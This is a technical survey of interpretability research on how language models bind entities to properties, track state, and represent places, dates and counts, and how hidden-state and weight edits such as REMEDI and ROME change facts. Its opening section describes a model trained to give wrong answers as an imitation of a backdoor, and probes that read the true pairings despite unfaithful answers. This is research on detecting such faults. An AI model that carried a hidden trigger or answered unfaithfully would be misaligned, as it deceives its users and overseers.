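On ordinary texts, asking the model works at least as well as using the probes, which were trained only on template sentences. Much of the probes' trouble with Spanish comes from the word probes, since the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the texts.

The probe's advantage appears when the model's answers are unfaithful to the text. Telling the model to answer the opposite ruins its answers but barely changes the probe's readout. This is a fairly easy test, because the instruction doesn't alter what the text says about Greg, and a model that processed both correctly would still represent him as a nurse. The last row shows a harder test, in which Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, imitating a backdoor (a hidden fault that only certain inputs trigger).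 The share of texts that the probe read perfectly fell from 26% to 9%, so the training changed more than the final choice of words. However, an overlap of 0.68 means that most of the pairings survived.

Another test used texts that state the sex of a nurse and a chief executive, sometimes against stereotype. The model's answers leaned towards the stereotype, and the probe's readings did too, but much less. Part of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model pairs each person with a sex, and no readout can recover a pairing that the model never formed.

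Models also mix up pairings on their own. *Legible Failures* (2026) used prompts that each assign new pairings, so the model can't answer from memory. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still found the right pairing more often than chance, by 0.196 on average across 14 models (95% interval 0.101 to 0.296). Editing hidden states to repair the answer brought a gain of 0.168 in eight models. The probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079. It outperformed entropy, a measure of how uncertain the output is, by only 0.025, and the true difference could be zero.

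### Entity and relation as coordinates

The similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third in texts with three people, a weakness that does not show up in texts with only two. Ordinary prose also requires more than a tag for the person. If Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin, both cities are linked to Jose, so the model has to track which one he was born in and which one he lives in.

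Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, proposed that the model assigns each property two numbers, which give the order in which the text introduces its entity and its relation. If Jose lives in Berlin, and he is the second person and residence the second relation, Berlin belongs in cell (2, 2). They fitted a linear regression to predict these two numbers from the hidden states of the property words at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, using texts on five topics, and did the same with Qwen3 8B. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The hidden states form a rough grid when plotted along the best two directions, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

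To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved the hidden state for "Berlin" step by step across the plane. They posed the question as an analogy (Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?) because asking directly where Jose lives would let the model find the answer by matching words. "Berlin" scored highest as an answer when its hidden state was in its own cell, and its score fell smoothly as the hidden state moved away. Shifting the example in the question one step along the relation axis raised the score of the property in the next cell and lowered the original answer's score. Changes in random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

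Entity and relation numbers follow the order of the text, so the grid might encode only position. To test this, Dai and colleagues removed or reordered some of the properties while keeping their original numbers. A map fitted to the altered texts still predicted the numbers in the original texts, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. This is evidence that the grid encodes more than position. However, the grid's location differs between topics, so a map fitted to one topic needs a correcting shift before it works well on another. All the texts were machine-written.

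On Feng and colleagues' stereotype test, the new readout was right 95% of the time when the text matched the stereotype and 94% when it didn't. If the same holds for the model in the earlier study, some of the bias found there came from a noisy similarity measure rather than from the model's pairings.

### Concepts without roles

The example of Ann and Bob matters for any tool that turns hidden states into a list of words. Such a list would be the same whether a model means to deceive its user or the other way round. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on the Jacobian lens, which links directions in the hidden state to words the model could say. They approximated each hidden state with up to 16 of these word directions and set the remainder aside. They then trained probes to tell whether, say, the doctor was the one who treated somebody or the one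 who received treatment. The sentences varied the word order and the grammatical construction, so neither gave the role away. The table shows the accuracy at the end of the sentence, where guessing gives 50%:

| Part of the hidden state | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Gemma-3-27B-IT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Remainder | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random subspace of matching size | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
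| Word directions | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

The word directions carry no more information about roles than a random subspace of the same size, and more flexible probes did not close the gap. The high scores in the first row come from probes that had seen the same pair of people in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested on a new one, accuracy fell to about 28% at the end of the sentence, which is worse than guessing, and was 59% to 64% at the word for the person. The probes therefore identified the roles of people they had seen in training very well, but did not find a general direction for "the one who acts".

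The interventions are less conclusive. Pushing along a fitted role direction changed whom two of the models named as the actor, but it didn't change how well the models kept the roles apart any more than pushing along the direction for someone not in the sentence. The pushes may have been too weak, because the editing method also failed a basic check. Swapping one person's word direction for another's should have raised the second person's probability by at least 0.05, but it never raised it by more than 0.0048.

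Deleting the ten most active word directions at the word for the person lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, but the model still correctly answered 92% of the questions that asked only which person matched a professional cue. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles. Binding therefore depends on something in this part of the hidden state in at least one model, although the probes could not read the roles there.

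### Looking the answer up when the question comes

Tags explain how a model could store a pairing, but not how it gets from the tag to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this step in stories about what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The main results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on 80 stories that it answers correctly.

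They call the mechanism a lookback, and it resembles finding a book by its shelf number. The model puts one copy of a reference number (the address) next to the information it may need later (the payload). It puts another copy (the pointer) at the token where it needs the information. Attention matches pointer to address and brings the payload forward. The reference numbers record the order of mention, such as first character or second drink. Answering the question takes two lookbacks:

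1. The hidden state for each drink contains the numbers of its character and container. The numbers for "Carla" and "cup" in the question match those at the second drink, and attention returns "second drink".
2. "Second drink" then serves as a pointer to the word itself, "coffee".

The evidence for the intermediate number comes from copying a hidden state between runs on two stories. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on another story, in which the right answer is tea and tea is the first drink. They copied that run's hidden state at the last token before the answer into the run on the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it at a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so at those layers the copied vector must have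 carried "first drink" and not yet the word "tea".

Another lookback handles sentences such as one stating that Carla can observe Bob. Prakash and colleagues could change the answer by copying that sentence's hidden states from another run, but only at layers 10 to 23. Copying the hidden states of the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between those two ranges they had to copy both, just as Feng and Steinhardt had to exchange both sets of tags to keep a pairing intact.

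This design suits a model that cannot revise its earlier hidden states. The question comes after the story, so the model stores addresses and payloads that would serve many questions, then does the matching when it processes the question.

Stories with two characters may make the mechanism look simpler than it is. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that looking up entities by position works for those near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable for those in the middle, and a story with only two entities has none in the middle. Across nine models and ten tasks, they found that models also look up the answer by the word it is paired with and by a pointer to the answer itself.

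### Is there a running record of the situation?

In dynamic semantics, each sentence updates a record of the situation, and the beaker experiments of Li and colleagues fit this account fairly well. Lookbacks suggest that a decoder-only model may not keep such a record, and Tang and colleagues tested this directly with Kim and Schuster's boxes.

Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token before the answer, "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects that the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama-13B, where chance is about 12%. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box in question, and was right close to 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. At that token, the model evidently represents the contents of the relevant box and very little about the other six.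 They also could not recover a box's updated contents at the phrase that changes them, such as an instruction to put a watch in Box 1. The box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers than its final contents, which would have happened if the model replayed the changes in order.

Their explanation is that the model collects all the relevant statements in parallel once it has identified which box matters. The errors with removed objects, such as the missing pill, come from a tag that suppresses the object as an answer for every box. Cancelling the tag partly corrected these errors.

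A linear probe on one token could miss a record that the model spreads over many tokens or stores non-linearly. Decoder-only models can maintain a full state in some settings, since a linear probe can read Othello-GPT's board after every move. The difference is probably that each Othello prediction depends on much of the board, whereas a sentence about Box 1 depends only on Box 1.

In the box texts, the answer is always a word that the model can look up. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task where no lookup is enough. Three or five objects change places up to 100 times, and the model has to give their order after every rearrangement. A model that applied one rearrangement per layer would need about 100 layers. The small Pythia and GPT-2 models that they trained used a faster method, which relies on the fact that rearrangements can be grouped:

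$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

Each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements, so the hidden state after layer $l$ covers the last $2^l$ of them, and seven layers are enough for 100. Two results fit this account. The length of sequence for which linear probes could read the final order grew roughly exponentially with depth, and patching experiments that restored the hidden states for the beginning of a sequence showed a matching pattern.

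Some of the models used a shortcut, first computing whether the number of two-object swaps was even or odd. This rules out half of the orders (three of six, for three objects), and the models used grouping for the rest. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models without the shortcut generally did better on longer sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of step-by-step simulation in any of the models.

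Halfway through the grouping method, a hidden state represents a change to the situation rather than the situation itself. For example, it may represent how the last eight rearrangements moved the objects, whatever their order was before. A probe for the current order would fail at that layer, even though the model is partway to the right answer. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same method on ordinary language, and Tang and colleagues suspect that models need it less when the text names the objects.

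So when a decoder-only model reads the story of the chest, it may not represent "the chest is empty" in any hidden state until a later sentence depends on that fact. To change the fact, an experimenter would have to edit either the stored records of the key and of its removal, or the hidden state at the later token where the model combines them.

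## Places, dates and counts

A drink is beer or coffee, and a chest is empty or not, but latitudes, birth years and counts vary by degree. For such a quantity, a linear readout outputs a number instead of a probability:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Equal steps along $w$ add equal amounts to the estimate, wherever they start. If $w$ also worked as a writing direction, an experimenter could make the year in a model's answer slightly later or much later by choosing the size of the edit.

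### Reading a map from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract an actual map from the Llama 2 models. They ran names of places, people and works through a model and stored the hidden state of each name's last token. They then fitted a linear probe to the true coordinates or dates. If each row of $A$ is one hidden state and the same row of $Y$ holds its coordinates, the probe's weights $W$ minimise

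$$\lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. This method, called ridge regression, makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to memorise its training examples. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model. An $R^2$ of 0 means the probe predicts no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Names | $R^2$ | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
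|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

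Replacing the linear probe with a small non-linear network never raised $R^2$ by more than 0.015 for this model. Locations in New York were the hardest to predict, probably because few of the city's schools and bridges are well known.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own map. Suppose the hidden state contains no coordinates, only a separate yes-or-no direction for each country. A probe could set its weights for each direction to the coordinates of that country's centre. It would then place each town at the centre of its country and score well, but the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

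To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the training data, so that such a probe would have no weight for it. The last two columns of the table show the effect. The error for a name is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is, and guessing gives 0.5. For places in the world, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far better than chance. The probes put a missing country in roughly the right direction from the average training place, but not in the right spot. They call this weak evidence for real coordinates, because yes-or-no directions for larger regions could produce the same result. For dates, leaving out a whole century of historical figures barely changed the error.

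### Does the model use the map?

A model might contain a genuine map that has no effect on what it writes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) traced the coordinates that can be read from a model to regularities in text. For example, how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this kind of regularity shapes the vectors in simple word-embedding models, which learn from which words appear near each other, and found that large language models match the predictions. A map could therefore arise from word statistics whether or not any later layer uses it.

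Gurnee and Tegmark's own causal tests were small. They looked for single neurons (units inside a feed-forward step) whose weights resembled the probe's direction. In Llama 2 7B, they held one such "time neuron" at a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences about when a work was written. This changed the predicted decade in all three prompts they tried, which were about a song, a film and a book, but they did not edit the map itself.

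In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the representation of location in two smaller models. In GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, they changed a city's hidden state in small steps that made a coordinate probe more or less accurate, then tested whether the model could name the city's country. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true coordinates and fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from them.

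Chen and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arose because the model already used its spatial information about as well as it could. However, steps away from the truth can continue indefinitely, so they may simply have damaged the hidden state. Moving a city to a particular new place is a better test, because damage alone would not favour the new country. When they moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but the top answer was still Japan. These scores came from a separate classifier they trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's next-word predictions. In this small model, the coordinates seem to influence later layers without determining which country scores highest.

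### Making a birth year later

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, achieved much finer control. They asked Llama 2 13B for the birth year of each of 1,000 well-known people, and recorded its answer $y_e$ and the hidden state $x_e$ of the name's last token, about 30% of the way through the layers. Because they used the model's own answers as labels instead of the true dates, they were looking for whatever in the hidden state predicts the output.

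Their method is partial least squares regression. Principal component analysis, a more common choice, finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, for whatever reason. Partial least squares finds the directions along which hidden states vary most together with the answers. With bars for averages, the first direction is

$$u_1 \;\propto\; \sum_e (y_e - \bar{y})(x_e - \bar{x})$$

This sum gives positive weights to the hidden states of people born late and negative weights to those of people born early, while differences unrelated to birth year tend to cancel. The procedure then removes what $u_1$ explains and repeats the calculation to find $u_2$, $u_3$ and so on. Seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional space were enough to predict birth years with an $R^2$ of 0.91. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the years among the people, the method found no predictive directions.

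They edited a birth year by adding $\alpha u_k$ to the hidden states of up to four tokens around the name, in five neighbouring layers. They limited $\alpha$ to a range based on their training data, rescaled here to run from −1 to 1. The table shows the model's answers about the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902.

| $\alpha$ | Year, editing along $u_1$ | Year, editing along $u_5$ |
|---|---|---|
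| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

The effect along $u_5$ is monotonic, so a larger $\alpha$ never gives an earlier year. This is the clearest case so far of an edit whose size helps an experimenter predict its effect, but only the order of the answers is predictable. The method doesn't predict that an $\alpha$ of 0.4 will give 1957, or that the answer will jump from 1968 to 2012. For the population of Zittau, a German town, the smallest increase moved the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and the largest gave 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model favours numbers that are frequent in its training text.

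They scored each edit by the rank correlation between $\alpha$ and the answer, which is 1 for a perfectly monotonic effect. The average for birth years was 0.84 across 100 new people. Properties that were easy to read were not always easy to edit. Elevation was the hardest property to read, with an $R^2$ of 0.43, but one of the easiest to edit, with a correlation of 0.88. Longitude was much easier to read, but its correlation was only 0.55, perhaps partly because longitudes wrap around at 180 degrees. For Popper, $u_1$ is the direction most closely tied to birth years, but $u_5$ controls the answer better.

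The edits were also not very specific. Moving a person's representation along the birth-year directions also changed the model's answer about the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of that is reasonable, since people rarely live past 100. But across all the properties tested, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, at 0.65 against 0.53. These directions may partly encode larger or smaller numbers in general, which the model then turns into a year or a height depending on the question.

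### Days, months and curved paths

A line has two ends, but the week has none, since Monday follows Sunday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the hidden states for days and months lie in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To read the day, they trained a linear map from the hidden state to two numbers. For day $d$, counted from 0 to 6, the target was

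$$\text{circle}(d) = \big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\; \sin(2\pi d/7)\big)$$

This readout is still linear, but the day corresponds to an angle instead of a position along a line.

To test whether models use the circle of weekdays, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced Monday's point on the circle with another day's point. To remove any other copy of "Monday", they set the rest of that token's hidden state to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this edit shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the token's whole hidden state. When they moved the point inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

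GPT-2 also represents days in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so a well-formed circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B represents months in a circle but doesn't add them by going around it. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds six and eight in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. This could be compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues if a model uses the circle to identify the starting month and ordinary addition to calculate the answer.

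Curvature causes trouble for steering, which moves hidden states in a straight line. On a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, so the point halfway along the straight line between them is only

$$\cos(77^\circ) \approx 0.22$$

from the centre. That is far from every day. The path around the circle would instead pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. In tests on artificial curved data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that straight-line steering drifted further from the surface as the curvature and the strength of the edit increased.

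In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the hidden states for each answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the model's hidden state from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the most probable day changed in calendar order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day. The table shows how far the model's output probabilities strayed, over the whole path, from those it produces without edits (lower is better).

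| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The results for ages are the most relevant to birth years. Ages don't repeat in a cycle, but their hidden states still lie on a curve. This curvature may be one reason Popper's birth year moved in jumps, though nobody has tested this directly.

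Even when an edit follows the curve, some points along it may have no meaning in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the weekday edits at layer 2 instead of layer 28 of the same model. The output now stayed nearly constant around each day and switched quickly in between. They argue that the smooth transitions Wurgaft and colleagues found came from editing close to the output, where changes in the hidden state carry over almost directly to the word scores.

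Engels and colleagues had suggested that the gaps between days might represent the time of day, because "very early on Monday" moved the hidden state slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction that separates late from early changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the hidden states formed seven clusters with few states between them, once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shifts that a context causes in all seven days alike. However, days are already separate categories, so continuous quantities may behave differently.

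### A count that can be read but not moved

The number of items in a list should suit a linear edit well. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. Among 205 models, exact counting broke down at a median of 50 items. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, at lengths those models could handle, ridge regression on the hidden state of the prompt's last token predicted counts left out of its training data with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.999.

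Next they set the hidden state's coordinate along this count direction to the value for another count. If the model took its answer from the coordinate, changing it from the value for 20 to the value for 40 should have changed the answer to 40. The answer stayed the same at essentially every layer they tested, in all six models. The one exception was in the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, where extreme edits in late layers occasionally produced the same wrong number whatever the target count.

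An edit can fail for reasons that have little to do with its direction, such as being too small. In the last layer of one model, however, a shift of 20 counts moved the hidden state by 57% of the distance between real states for different counts, and the answer did not change. Random shifts of the same length, and of four times that length, did not change it either. The count direction was therefore no more effective than a random one, but the random shifts also show that large changes to the hidden state at this token generally don't affect the answer.

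Dai and Fan showed that editing at this token can change the answer, at least in the last layer. They replaced the token's whole hidden state there with one from a prompt with a different count, and the first token of the answer then matched the other prompt's in 20 of 20 trials for every model. Transplanting only the count coordinate never changed the answer to the other prompt's, so the coordinate is not sufficient. Transplanting everything else worked as well as transplanting the whole state, so a matching coordinate is not necessary either.

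The second part of that test is less informative than it seems, because the count coordinate held only 3% to 9% of the energy (squared length) of the difference between two hidden states. A transplant without it is still nearly a full transplant. Dai and Fan conclude only that this linear coordinate does not carry the answer. They found a better candidate in the directions that the unembedding uses to score number tokens. Transplanting just that component changed the first token as intended in five of the six models. It did the same when the task was to copy a number or look one up in a list, so these directions are used for writing numbers in general, not just for counting.

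The null result also applies only to the last token. When Dai and Fan shifted the count at all the items in the string, using several directions instead of one, the answer moved in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item they shifted the count by. The same edit at the last token alone had little effect, so the extra directions cannot explain the difference. In the other three models, the answer barely moved, perhaps because Dai and Fan did not test the layers where those models use the count.

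The location of the edit may also explain much of the contrast with birth years. Heinzerling and Inui changed the hidden states around the person's name in five early layers, before later layers turned the information into an answer. Dai and Fan's unsuccessful edits changed one layer at the token where the model was about to answer, and later layers could still recompute the count from the items themselves.

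## Editing an entity so that generated text follows a new fact

Dai and Fan's count direction was easy to read but nearly useless for editing. One way around this problem is to skip the probe and train the edit on its effect on the model's text. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) does this with an editor called REMEDI, short for "representation mediation". REMEDI turns a plain-language description of an attribute, such as "plays the oboe", into a vector to add to the hidden state of a name. Inverting a linear approximation of a relation also gives an edit, but only for relations that a linear map approximates well.

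Li and Andreas had worked on the beaker probe, but they decided against training a probe of that type to detect attributes and using its reading direction for "plays the oboe" as the edit. They rejected this approach because the training only rewards distinguishing entities that have the attribute from those that lack it, whether or not any later layer responds to the direction.

### Training the edit by its effect

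REMEDI computes a new hidden state $z$ for the entity:

$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{entity}}$ is the original hidden state of the name, and $h_{\text{attr}}$ is the average hidden state over the tokens of the description. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the language model. The added vector, $W h_{\text{attr}} + b$, does not depend on $h_{\text{entity}}$, so REMEDI amounts to steering one token at one layer with a vector computed from a description.

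To make John an oboist, it works as follows:

1. The model processes "plays the oboe", and REMEDI averages the hidden states of those tokens to get $h_{\text{attr}}$.
2. REMEDI multiplies the average by $W$ and adds $b$.
3. The model starts a new run on "John went to work at". At the chosen layer, REMEDI adds its vector to the hidden state of "John".
4. The remaining layers run as usual. Later tokens take in the edited state through attention, and the predicted continuation changes from "the store" to "the concert hall".

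A training example consists of a prompt, an entity in it, a description and the continuation that the edit should produce. The editor minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(t_{\text{new}} \mid z) \;+\; \lambda_1 \log P(t_{\text{old}} \mid z) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_i^{\text{edited}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{original}}\big)$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the desired continuation, here "the concert hall". The second penalises the continuation that the model would have predicted before the edit. This matters for famous entities, because a model that strongly associates London Bridge with London has to lose that association as well as gain a new one. The third term covers the words between the name and the prediction. It uses $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalise an edit that makes "concert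 hall" likely straight after "John". Without this term, the editor could succeed by making the model predict the target everywhere.

### Occupations from one sentence

The first test used people the model knew nothing about. Hernandez, Li and Andreas took one sentence from each of several thousand professional biographies, shortened the person's name to a first name, and asked the model to choose the person's occupation from a list of 28. They avoided the opening sentence because it often states the job.

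GPT-J's output often didn't reflect the biographical sentence in its prompt. When that sentence mentioned Anita's legal office, the generated text described her as a Licensed Practical Nurse who "has been practicing law for over 30 years". With REMEDI's edit, the text described her as an attorney and listed her bar memberships. REMEDI made its vector from the same biographical sentence, so the edit added no information about Anita that wasn't already in the prompt.

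| Correct occupation (%) | Biography in prompt | Biography in prompt, plus edit | Name only | Name only, plus edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 8 | 8 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-J | 55 | 71 | 5 | 66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71 | 72 | 4 | 64 |

In GPT-J, the vector alone worked better (66%) than the sentence alone (55%). The editor was trained only on prompts without biographies, but it also helped when the prompt included one. A measure of repetitiveness in the generated text barely changed.

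However, the comparison favours the editor, which was trained on 5,000 biographies labelled with the right occupation, while the unedited model had to infer the task from the prompt. $W$ may simply have learned to sort biographies into 28 occupations. A linear classifier trained on the same labels would have shown how much of the gain comes from sorting, but the editor is compared here only with the unedited model.

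The vector's advantage over the prompt also disappears in Llama 2 13B, the strongest of the three models. This model already uses the biography in the prompt well, so adding the vector raises its accuracy by only one point, and the vector alone does worse than the text alone. Hernandez, Li and Andreas acknowledge that most of their example prompts work in GPT-4 without any edit, but they expect subtler versions of the same failures in more complex prompts.

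### Overwriting a known fact

Changing what a model already associates with a famous entity is harder. The standard test is CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to evaluate edits to a model's weights. Each record replaces a true object with a false one to which the model initially tends to give a lower probability, such as changing the footballer Megan Rapinoe's sport to tennis. An edit succeeds if the false object becomes more probable than the true one, even if neither is the model's top choice.

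CounterFact also checks neighbours, which are other subjects for which the original fact is true and should stay true. For Rapinoe these would be other footballers. Hernandez, Li and Andreas trained REMEDI on 5,000 records and tested it on 5,000 others in GPT-J:

| Method | Edit succeeds (%) | Neighbours (%) | Essence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 40.5 | 21.6 | 591.4 |
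| Replace the entity's name | 79.9 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 33.0 | 613.3 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 24.8 | 33.6 | 598.8 |
| Fine-tune the weights | 100.0 | 10.6 | 28.6 | 23.5 | 381.3 |
| ROME (weight edit) | 100.0 | 79.1 | 27.0 | 43.0 | 620.1 |

Consistency measures how closely the wording of the generated text matches reference texts about entities that really have the new attribute. Fluency falls when the text is repetitive. Essence compares the model's continuations of "London Bridge is" before and after the edit.

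REMEDI succeeds 18 percentage points more often than stating the fact in the prompt, and its success rate falls only to 95.5% for attributes absent from the editor's training data. The gain over prompting persists in Llama 2 13B (98% against 84%), unlike the gain on occupations. These edits worked best at layer 1, whereas edits to occupations worked about equally well in early and middle layers. This fits the earlier finding that the first layers add remembered facts to a name, so an edit that has to override those facts should come early.

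The essence score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the other rows. Replacing the name, such as writing "Harrods" in place of the headquarters of Versace, produces text about a different entity and scores 7.5. Stating the fact in the prompt scores 40.5. REMEDI scores 24.8, about halfway between them. Some of the drop from 40.5 is legitimate, because an edit that succeeds more often should also change the text more often. But some edits also damaged the text. When the edit moved the origin of Wiener schnitzel to Japan, GPT-J described it as a Japanese anime series. An edit about a footballer's position made the model repeat "quarterback" over and over, and an edit to the network that broadcast the sitcom *My Name Is Earl* also moved the show to the 1970s.

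One possible cause is the size of the edits. On CounterFact, the added vector is usually much longer than the hidden state it modifies, and the edited state can be more than twice as long as the original. For the people in the biographies, the added vector is much shorter than the hidden state. Hernandez, Li and Andreas are unsure whether the long vectors are abnormal for the model, since the length of ordinary hidden states also varies greatly between kinds of text.

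### Changing the weights instead

ROME, the strongest weight editor in the table, also starts by looking for a vector that produces the desired text, but then builds it into the model permanently. Meng and colleagues treat one matrix $M$ in a middle feed-forward step as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key $k_*$ is the input that arrives at the last token of the subject's name. ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new object, then changes $M$ so that $k_*$ returns it:

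$$\hat{M} = M + \frac{(v_* - M k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat{M}k_* = v_*$, as intended. For the key $k$ of any other subject, the output changes by

$$(\hat{M} - M)\,k = \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - M k_*)$$

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap, after allowing for what most keys have in common. If it is 0.1 for another footballer, Rapinoe's edit also applies to that player at a tenth of its strength. A weight edit can therefore affect anyone with a similar key, even if the text doesn't mention the person the edit was about.

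ROME probably causes less spillover than the table suggests. Hernandez, Li and Andreas interpret its score of 79.1% as meaning that it changes related facts about 21% of the time. But in the original test by Meng and colleagues, GPT-J scored only 83.0% before any edit, and ROME scored 78.9%. If both tests used the same score, as the similar numbers suggest, ROME lowers it by about four points. Fine-tuning causes far more spillover under either interpretation.

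REMEDI's perfect score follows from the method's design, so it isn't really an experimental result. The edit exists only while the model processes a chosen mention of a chosen entity, so the original model handles a prompt about another footballer. Stating the fact in the prompt scores 100% for the same reason. The drawback is that someone has to decide when to apply the edit.

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what happens when a program makes that decision. It changes the hidden state of the prompt's last token at the final layer, but only when a detector judges the prompt close enough to the texts used to define the edit. On CounterFact, it left unrelated facts unchanged 85% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 86% in Llama 2 7B, compared with 83% and 93% for ROME. So the automatic version lost much of the advantage that hidden-state edits have over ROME, and did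 worse than ROME in Llama.

SAKE also replaces the fixed vector with an affine map $h \mapsto Ah + b$, whose effect depends on the hidden state. It fits the map so that edited hidden states have the same average and the same pattern of variation as states from prompts that already produce the new answer. When Scialanga and colleagues matched only the averages, which amounts to adding a fixed vector, the edit carried over to paraphrases 35% of the time in GPT-2 XL, compared with 85% for the full map. REMEDI edits a different token at a different layer, so this result may not apply to it directly.

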